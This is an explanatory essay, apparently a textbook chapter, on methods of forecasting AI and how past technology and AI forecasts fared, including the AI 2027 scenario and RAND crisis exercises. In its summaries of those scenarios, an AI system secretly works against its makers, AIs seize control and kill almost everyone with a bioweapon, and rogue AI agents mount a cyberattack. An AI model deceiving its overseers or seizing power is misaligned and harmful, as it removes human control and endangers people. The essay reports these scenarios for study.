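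Treating linked premises as separate can make their combined probability too low. Suppose there are two equally plausible views of AI. On the pessimistic view, two premises each have a 90% chance of being true, and on the other, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the premises separately gives each 50% and multiplies them to get 25%. But if the first premise is true, the pessimistic view is probably right, and the second premise's chance rises to 82%. The chance that both are true is therefore 41%. Carlsmith's method allows for this by asking for each premise's probability given the earlier ones, but people may not adjust enough when they follow it.

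Another objection is that a chain covers only one route to the outcome, and other routes would add to the total probability. A further objection is that people who dislike giving extreme answers will get a small number from any long chain, since ten premises at 80% each multiply to 11%. A sceptic can reply that someone who wants a large number can use fewer steps or leave out a step that might fail. It helps to divide the same argument in two ways and compare the totals.

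### Biological anchors

AI timeline models also depend on linked assumptions, but many of these are growth rates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her model has four main inputs: how much computation the training would need with 2020 methods, how fast better methods reduce that amount, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how much someone would pay for the training.

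Cotra estimated the amount of computation from biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest was all the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation our evolutionary ancestors' brains did, about 10⁴¹. Several estimates in between were based on how large a neural network might have to be and how long it would take to train. Cotra weighted the anchors by her own judgement, and the model gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

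The range between the anchors affects the forecast more than anything else. Suppose that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and better methods halve the amount needed at the same rate. Each factor of ten then takes about four years, so the 17 factors of ten between the lowest and highest anchors take about 70 years if spending does not grow. Yudkowsky objected that none of the anchors is informative, because AI does not use computation the way brains or evolution do. Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison with the brain in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010.

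In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Her framework stayed much the same, but her assumptions had changed. She had come to think that less demanding training might be enough, and that AI able to automate AI research would count as the milestone.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The timeline model published with the scenario *AI 2027* used the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a human. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons to the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

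In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique explaining that this curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and a half and the one after that about four, and the endless series adds up to 50 months. The date is the same whether today's systems can do tasks that take one second or one week. The physicist also argued that the curve fitted past data badly, that part of the published method had no effect on the simulation, and that a graph the forecasters had shared did not come from the model.

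Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, acknowledged and corrected several errors. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that a system able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must speed up at some point for such a system to exist. This argument supports eventual acceleration but doesn't establish when it starts or how fast it is, and the forecast date depends on both. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028.

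The AI Futures Project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, on 31 December 2025, and updated its forecasts in April and August 2026. The model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The August version added two other ways to estimate the date, by extrapolating AI companies' revenue and by extrapolating uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters explained that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and that disagreements about the curve's acceleration could produce vastly different dates, which was much of titotal's complaint.

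In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI now doubles programmers' speed, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows change one input at a time.

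| Uplift now | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift needed | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |

The model is fairly insensitive to the uplift needed, the hardest input to know. It is more sensitive to present uplift, which people can measure but don't yet agree on. METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in its study. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about four times, which may be too high because of their enthusiasm.

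Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when he noticed that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement deserves less weight than agreement among three separate forecasts would, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods and they share the rest of the model. The forecasters have also clarified that their dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who thinks governments may slow it down should expect a later date.

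### Ascher on core assumptions

In 1978 the political scientist William Ascher published a study of past forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that their accuracy depended mainly on their core assumptions, the forecaster's basic view of the conditions in which a trend would develop. The choice of method mattered much less, and a sophisticated method could not make up for wrong core assumptions. Ascher also described "assumption drag", in which forecasters kept using assumptions after evidence had contradicted them. For example, when the baby boom began, American population forecasters were slow to stop assuming the low birth rates of the 1930s.

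Ascher's cases were not about AI, and forecasters who chose different methods often differed in other ways, so the comparison was not an experiment. Still, the history of *AI 2027* fits his finding. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), its forecasters studied Kokotajlo and Lifland's models in 2025 and adapted them. They reached a median of 2032 for superhuman coders, later than either man's forecast, because they expected more trouble from research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, partly because they now expected the time horizon to double every four months instead of every five and a half, and partly because new coding agents had impressed them.

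A reader can apply Ascher's finding to a timeline model by identifying the assumption that would change the date most if it were wrong, then checking what evidence supports it. In Cotra's model, this is the amount of computation needed. In the uplift method, it is the assumption that a trend measured while AI assists programmers will continue until AI replaces them. Kokotajlo and Lifland revise their growth rates within months, so assumption drag is not an obvious problem in their case. But the last programming tasks may be much harder to automate than the earlier ones, and early growth rates cannot rule that out.

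## Writing scenarios and running exercises

A timeline model produces a date, but a government that expects an automated coder in 2030 still has to work out what companies, rival states and its own officials might do in the years around it, and growth rates are little help with that. Herman Kahn wrote scenarios about nuclear war for a similar reason. A scenario writer has to decide who moves first, what the other side knows, and when either could still stop, whereas a planner can warn that a crisis "might escalate" without deciding any of this.

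In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and to the points where somebody could choose differently.

### The least surprising world

When Kahn turned from nuclear crises to society as a whole, he also wanted a baseline. He and Wiener described their method for building one in an essay for *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of *Daedalus* with papers from Daniel Bell's working group. They identified 13 long-term trends, such as urbanisation and the growing capacity for mass destruction. They grouped major events since 1900 into 33-year periods to see how each period differed from the last, and projected figures such as population and national income.

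They extended the trends that grew smoothly out of the present into a "surprise-free" projection, which they defined as one that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. They called the resulting world the standard world and added "canonical variations", in which the world became, for example, more integrated or more disorderly.

The term "surprise-free projection" is misleading, because it does not imply that there will be no surprises. Kahn and Wiener imagined a projection that someone might have made in 1900, of a Western-dominated world with parliamentary government and general confidence in progress. By 1933 there had been a world war, the fall of five dynasties, the rise of communism and fascism, and the Great Depression. They thought hardly any forecaster in 1900 would have predicted most of this.

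### Three miracles at Shell

Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, took up Kahn's scenarios and his phrase "surprise-free", but used them for a different purpose. In two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles, Wack recalled that his group's first scenarios had only combined obvious uncertainties, which gave managers nothing to act on. The managers had spent their careers in a business where oil was cheap and supply grew every year, and they assumed this would continue.

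In 1972, the year before the October 1973 oil crisis, the group therefore worked out what would have to happen for the managers to be right. Companies would have to find new oil at an extraordinary rate. Exporting countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, even when they could not spend the money. And a market with almost no spare capacity would have to avoid any disruption from war, accidents or cold winters. Wack called this the three-miracle scenario. He wanted managers to see for themselves that their ordinary expectations depended on all three, and to take the alternatives seriously.

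Shell's scenarios became the most famous success in scenario planning, but the evidence for it is mostly the recollections of Shell's planners, and nobody can say how the company would have done without the scenarios. By Wack's own account, the 1972 scenarios aroused interest but did not change what much of the company did. He later recommended "one plus two" scenarios, meaning the surprise-free view, with its weak points exposed, and two quite different worlds. He warned against offering a high, a middle and a low version of the same future, because managers would choose the middle one and treat it as a forecast.

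Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell, popularised a procedure that many organisations still use in some form. For the council, it would work as follows.

1. Name the decision. The council must decide by next spring whether to sign a ten-year contract for home visits.
2. List whatever could affect it, such as wages, housing, robot prices and residents' attitudes.
3. Separate what is nearly settled from what is uncertain. The number of residents over 75 in 2031 is nearly settled, since almost all of them are already alive and over 65.
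4. Choose the two uncertainties that matter most, here whether robots work in small flats and whether residents accept them, and combine them into four possible worlds.
5. Write a short history of how each world came about, and drop any that makes no sense.
6. Test the decision in each world.
7. Choose early signs that would show which world is arriving.

The European think tank CFG built its AI scenarios in a similar way. It started with a systematic framework, then revised its drafts with help from its own staff and an independent group of experts.

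### Why detail is persuasive

Wack needed vivid scenarios to change managers' minds, but vividness has a drawback. Suppose the council's planner writes a five-step story in which a company sells a robot small enough for an old flat, the price falls, the council starts a rental scheme, residents accept the machines, and the machines prove reliable. Each step has an 80% chance of happening, independently of the others.

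| Steps that must happen | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |

The story has a one-in-three chance of coming true, although a reader would find every step likely. Each added detail makes a story less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. But details also supply causes, and people tend to find an event more believable when they can see how it would happen.

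The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension.

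As with Carlsmith's premises, the chance of the whole story would be higher if success at one step made the later ones more likely. If success at the first step raised the chance of each later one to 95%, the whole story would have a 65% chance, still less than the 80% chance of the first step alone.

An outcome can be likely even if a particular story leading to it is not. Robots might reach 10% of the council's households without a rental scheme, so the chance of that outcome could be well above 33%. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Lifland makes the related point that a writer who chooses the most likely event at every step ends up with a story that has too few extraordinary events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen. Over two years, however, the chance that it happens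 at least once is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Kahn and Wiener's projection from 1900 would have failed for this reason. Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* probably contained too few extraordinary events, though he expects that critics would have focused on any he added.

### How AI 2027 was written

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a more engaging style. Lifland wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, and Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision. They drew on more than a dozen exercises in which people played out the arrival of AGI, and hundreds of people reviewed the text.

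For 2025 and 2026, the authors mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They considered the story after 2026 much less well grounded, because by then AI would be speeding up AI research and changing those trends. According to AXRP, the published timeline model did little to determine the story's dates. The authors finished the model late, when moving events by a year would have required extensive rewriting, so it mainly explained a view they already held. The model and the story are therefore not separate evidence for 2027.

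In the story, China steals a leading American company's best AI model in early 2027, and AI systems take over AI research during the year. Then an employee leaks evidence that the newest system is working against its makers, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee votes to continue, and AI systems gradually take control and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it votes to slow down, and the company switches to a safer design, which works.

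Lifland gives several reasons for the second ending. The team wanted to show what success would require, and feared that readers would think them overconfident if they published only one ending. They also tried to write a version in which humanity had plenty of time to make AI safe, but could not make the international politics believable. That failure may be informative, though it could also reflect the limits of what four people could imagine.

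The authors doubted some of the scenario's most memorable details. They had to give the AI systems particular goals, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of those goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. He thinks it less than 50% likely that AI systems with goals of their own would kill everyone, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the ending. A reader who remembers the biological weapon may come away more certain of extinction than the authors were.

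The authors wanted readers to be able to check the scenario. Numerical forecasts run beside the text, and the project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Lifland was disappointed that people wrote so few good alternatives. He had earlier helped run a workshop where participants wrote their own five-stage scenarios. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* says that one reason to write scenarios is to register forecasts that can later be compared with reality. It also describes a useful question participants asked about each other's scenarios, which was when they would expect superintelligence if events matched the scenario up to a given stage. Their answers turn a story into a series of conditional forecasts, so a wrong early detail doesn't make the rest useless.

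### The year in the title

In AI 2027, 2027 was the mode of the forecast for AGI, the single most likely year for it to arrive. Many readers took it for the median, the year by which AGI had an even chance of arriving. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

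Alexander had acknowledged some of this in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, which is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the writing, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and would be annoying to change. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a four-in-five chance that events would go more slowly.

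But the scenario's wording encouraged the misreading. In the copy that a reader called Manuel posted on a discussion forum, the summary describes it as the authors' "best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. A note inside the story says that AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything over the course of 2027, and calls this "roughly our median guess". The phrase probably refers to the speed of the change rather than the year, since the note adds that the change could be five times slower or faster, but a reader could easily miss the difference.

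The confusion grew when the authors published their new model at the end of 2025 and newspapers reported that they had pushed back their date for the end of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in January that they had never been confident of 2027, and that the articles had compared their old mode with new medians. Some journalists had also mistaken dates based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's.

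| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026, correction | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo had moved his date back by about two and a half years, but a reader who took 2027 as his original date would have thought the delay was a year longer. When Lifland drafted the story, his own median forecast was eleven years later than the story's date. The authors added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed their website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first. These changes were sensible, but they came nine months after publication and left the title as it was.

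Kahn and Wiener had been no clearer. The preface to the Daedalus issue explains that the aim was less to predict than to suggest alternative futures, and Bell wrote that no reliable methods of prediction existed. Yet Kahn and Wiener's essay in that issue lists 100 areas in which innovation will "almost certainly" occur, under a heading that calls them only "likely". If "likely" means a 70% chance, about 30 should fail to appear, whereas "almost certainly" suggests only a few failures. They also forecast how the world's economies would rank in 2000, called the ranking "not wholly unreasonable", and declined to defend its order in detail. Kokotajlo and Lifland published probabilities and recorded when they changed their minds, which makes their hedging much easier to judge.

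At one of the group's meetings, Kahn argued that people who describe a future wrongly bear less responsibility than people who give wrong advice about policy. The AI Futures Project has since published both a forecast and policy advice. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls the project's *AI 2027* a descriptive forecast and announces a scenario showing how the American government should act. The project released that scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The project has a good argument for presenting policy as a scenario. If nobody can write a plausible story in which a proposal makes things better, the proposal probably has a fault that an abstract summary would hide.

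### Playing through a crisis

A scenario's author decides what every character does. In an exercise, other people make some of those decisions, and they may do something the author had not thought of.

The AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players based on its scenario, *AI 2027*. The game begins in April 2027, after which the project no longer considers its story close to a robust prediction. It has run the exercise more than 30 times. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few with a world war. The superintelligence result is weak evidence about the real world, because AI abilities in the game grow at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, according to *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a player's account of one session. Players can change what governments do about AI, but much of the pace of AI progress is set before the game starts.

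Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in RAND's Day After AGI series in about a year. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours as the president's senior security advisers, with a facilitator as national security adviser. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead and recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. The designers cite an earlier RAND method, also called the Day After, which RAND developed in the 1990s for exercises about nuclear proliferation. The citation documents the series' descent from that method, but not from the political games of the 1950s.

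One scenario, Robot Insurgency, opens with a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players' advice depended on who they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
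| An AI system outside human control | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

A government could hardly prepare to fight China while cooperating closely with it. Players therefore wanted a faster way to identify an attacker, and looked for measures that would help in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. In the second half of the exercise, they learned that AI agents were responsible.

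Another scenario, Two Moonshots, starts with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. In *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that in six runs, the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures that would bypass normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. A forecast of just "AGI by 2030" could therefore lead two officials who both believe it to opposite recommendations.

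These exercises are better at finding missing plans than at predicting what governments will do. About two-thirds of the 50 players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the organisers adjusted the scenario between runs. Players also know that nobody will die. The organisers have since run the format with people closer to real decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals had exploited a government-backed AI model.

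### One vivid path or several plain ones

Governments have generally preferred a set of scenarios to a single story. In 2023 the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one in which highly capable AI behaves unpredictably, one in which AI disrupts employment, and one in which it disappoints. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, covers a range of futures and urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging ones.

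A set like this makes it harder to mistake a scenario for a forecast, and an official can test one plan against every scenario in it. But plain scenarios are easy to forget. With five of them, readers may also assume that each has a one-in-five chance, or choose the one that requires the least change. If the set is broad enough to cover almost any outcome, no outcome can count against its authors. *AI 2027* did expose its authors to the risk of being wrong. It also got far more attention than they expected, and a table of uncertainties would probably not have drawn as much.

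Sarma and colleagues advise planners to spend less time debating precise probabilities and to prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and difficult, especially those for which nobody has a plan. They compare this to the Pentagon's planning for a war over Taiwan, which goes ahead without agreement on how likely the war is. They also want governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. Triggers would include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks unaided, or automating more than half of AI research. Some decisions, such as how to help workers who lose their jobs, can wait for events, but others, such as investing in innovation, should go ahead whatever the timeline. They admit that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, much of this preparation may come too late.

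This is good advice for contingency plans, which are cheap compared with the disasters they address. It is less helpful when preparing for one future makes another more expensive. Suppose the council can replace its ten-year contract for home visits with a series of short ones. The short contracts would cost $1 million more over the decade if robots don't catch on, but save $4 million if they do. They are the better choice if the chance of robots catching on is above 20%, since 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. The council can use the scenarios to work out what to compare, but it needs some view of the probability to choose. A rough estimate is enough here, because 35% and 60% both favor the short contracts.

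The council should base the decision on a few plain scenarios, with a rough probability for each. It could then write one detailed story about the future that would most damage its plan, perhaps one in which it cuts home visits and the robot rental company goes bankrupt in January. The council should state on the first page that this story is unlikely and give its probability. It would use the story to work out who would visit the residents that week.

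## Checking old forecasts against what happened

The council needs a rough probability for each of its scenarios, so the accuracy of past forecasts matters. Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, but many older forecasts about technology, and some recent ones about AI, can now be checked against what happened.

### How to make a fair check

Suppose the council finds a 2016 report with 20 forecasts about care technology in 2026. A planner who leafs through it will mostly notice the striking successes and failures. A fairer check takes four steps.

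1. List every forecast in the report, including the dull ones, before looking up any outcomes.
2. Write down the rules. The judges need to know whether an invention that arrived a year late counts, and what to do with a forecast that is half right.
3. Have several people judge each forecast separately, and record how often they disagree.
4. Compare the result with a simple rule that anyone could have followed at the time.

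A report's forecasts can be right more often than not and still be less accurate than a prediction of no change. If the judges find that 12 of the 20 forecasts came true, but someone who predicted no change would have been right 14 times, the council would have done better to assume no change than to rely on the report.

How far ahead the forecasts looked also matters. Analysts who checked technology forecasts for the US Defense Department found that those looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones, and that forecasts based on quantitative information did better than others. Mullins, in a study for Open Philanthropy, set out to test whether this held outside technology by checking at least 400 old long-range forecasts. Futures researchers in the 1960s had a harder task than AI forecasters, because they often looked 20 or 30 years ahead, while most of the AI forecasts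 that can be checked so far looked ahead four years or less.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 2002 Richard Albright checked the 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called "very likely" by 2000. He asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each one from 1 to 5. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good, while 3 meant "not yet", 4 wrong and 5 absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% were accurate by this measure, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016).

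The four best-rated forecasts were about cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home, and lasers. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and one for months or years. The other two were about using nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence. The judges agreed most on plainly worded forecasts and least on vague ones, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit.

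Albright's pass mark was strict. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. A more lenient rule would have produced a pass rate above 45%.

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on what Kahn and Wiener claimed. They wrote that one could find responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of each innovation before 2000, and that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95% of these estimates. The simplest way to score this is to treat every item as a forecast of 92.5%. Each success then scores 0.075², or about 0.006, and each failure scores 0.925², or about 0.856. With 45 successes and 55 failures, the average Brier score is about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. To beat 0.25 with forecasts of 92.5%, Kahn and Wiener would have needed at least 72 successes.

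This reading may be wrong, because agreeing that an event is very likely is not the same as giving it a 92.5% probability. Kahn and Wiener may have meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 items had a great likelihood of happening, and Muehlhauser suggests that "a great likelihood" could mean a probability of 65 to 90%. It is also hard to believe that they were nearly certain of innovations as radical as human hibernation. The table shows their Brier score if they gave every item the same probability.

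| Probability for every item | Brier score with 45 successes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.34 |
| 92.5% | 0.47 |

Muehlhauser still prefers the harsher reading, because Kahn and Wiener followed the 100 innovations with 25 "less likely" ones. They described these as having even odds, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the shorter list, they must have given each of the 100 a probability above 83%. This is a lot to infer from a loose phrase, since they may only have meant that the shorter list was less likely on the whole. But they were overconfident even if they meant 65%.

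Nobody can tell whether 45 successes out of 100 showed any skill because, as Muehlhauser points out, there is no record of what other experts in 1967 thought of the same items. More cautious forecasters could have scored higher by filling the list with safe predictions, but readers would have learned less from it.

### What became of the 1964 forecasts

Gordon later checked the forecasts from his study with Helmer in what he called a cursory review. He listed 13 that were on target, including oral contraceptives, organ transplants, central data banks and automated translation. His five big misses were fusion power, general immunisation against infectious diseases, limited weather control, a manned landing on Mars, and a world population below six billion in 2000.

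These lists cover 18 forecasts, but four of the six panels alone dated 136 developments. Gordon was also judging his own study, and he gave credit for events that happened long after the panel expected them. In Gordon and Helmer's chart, the science panel's median date for automated translators appears to fall between 1971 and 1975. Anyone who planned around that date would have waited decades for a machine that translated well.

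The automation panel's record is mixed. Gordon and Helmer listed the panel's items in order of median date but printed only some of the dates in their text, so some dates in the table are ranges.

| Automation item | Median date in 1964 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links from shops to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–1979 | Spread widely in the 1980s |
| Office automation displaces a quarter of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Did not happen by then |
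| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Became common in the 2010s |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Out of reach until the language models of the 2020s |
| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | 1990–2010 | Available on home computers in the 1990s |

The panel's forecasts were fairly accurate for machines that only had to move and store information, but decades too early for machines that had to handle language or reason. Albright's judges also gave their best ratings to forecasts about communications and computers, though a handful of items is too few to establish a general pattern.

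Gordon and Helmer had also asked some panels for the year by which they were 90% confident an event would have happened. This was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave for an even chance. The median date for fusion power was 1986, 22 years away, so the 90% date would have been about 2004. The same calculation gives 90% dates of about 2011 for limited weather control and the high-IQ machine, and about 2018 for general immunisation. None of these arrived by its 90% date, and neither did translation with correct grammar, which had a 90% date of 1991 at the latest.

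Five failures do not prove much by themselves. At least 37 of the science and automation items had median dates no later than 2000, and a well-calibrated panel would have missed the 90% date for about four of them. Some of the vaguer items, such as the widespread use of robot services, would probably also count as failures. The panels were probably overconfident, but only a full count with agreed rules could show by how much.

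The population panel made the opposite mistake, expecting 5.1 billion people in 2000 when there were about 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that the forecast was well below what past growth implied. World population was about 3.1 billion in 1963 and growing by roughly 2% a year, which would have produced 6.4 billion by 2000, an error of 0.3 billion compared with the panel's 1 billion. The panel correctly expected growth to slow, but much sooner than it did. It also expected the population to be about eight billion in 2100, which RAND says was off by about 80 years.

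### A Delphi study seen eight years later

*Should we trust the oracle?* (Kreling, 1977) reports on a follow-up in which researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Kreling concluded that the value of the original study was in considerable doubt.

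People who judge their own forecasts usually have a reason to be lenient, so this result is more believable than Gordon's list of successes. But after eight years the contributors could judge only the forecasts that had come due or were obviously running late. Their disappointment with the project may also have made them harsher.

### Predictions of human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s. The predictions suggest that people have long expected it too soon. Whatever the year, the most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those that were still open.

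If people in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all expect AI in about 20 years, they are probably not basing that figure on the state of the technology. But the sample may exaggerate the pattern, because Armstrong and Sotala could collect only published predictions, and someone who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to write an article about it.

Narrower questions gave better results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when 32 specific milestones would be reached. It concluded, after the release of ChatGPT, that overall they had got the speed of progress "just right". But the AI blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

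These findings are compatible because the 32 milestones covered much more than language. At the time of Asterisk's check, AI could write a high-school essay but could not yet fold laundry or play the video game Angry Birds as well as people. If forecasters date some milestones too late and others too early, their average can look right even though many individual dates are wrong.

### Three benchmark results nobody much expected

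The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced probabilities that anyone can score. It included questions about how well AI would do on several benchmarks. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to three results that occurred.

| Group | Probabilities given | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% | 0.77 |
| Experts | 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% | 0.50 |

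Both groups did worse than someone who said 50% on every question, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. But choosing questions because the unlikely thing happened makes any forecaster look bad. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of 30 events, three of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but would score 0.81 on those three.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both did substantially better than educated members of the public. Superforecasters and experts expected too little progress in AI but too much improvement in climate technology. Their errors on AI therefore don't show that they always expected too little from technology, or that they were poor forecasters in general.

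### Forecasts for 2025

The group AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the outcomes. The starting values in the table include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which some respondents had not taken into account.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
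| Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

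Two forecasts were almost exact, three were clearly too low and two were too high. Most were much closer than a forecast of no change would have been. On the software benchmark, however, the median forecast missed by about seven percentage points, while predicting no change would have missed by nine. On public concern, predicting no change would have been much closer than the median.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most about $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

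Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer.

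AI Digest had recruited the respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Although the group expected far faster progress than most people do, it still badly underestimated revenue. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year was little evidence of whose AI timeline was right.

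### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the pace of events with the pace it had predicted. If a scenario has a company reach some level of revenue in six months and the company takes eight, reality has moved at six-eighths, or 75%, of the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, puts the overall pace at about 65% of the prediction.

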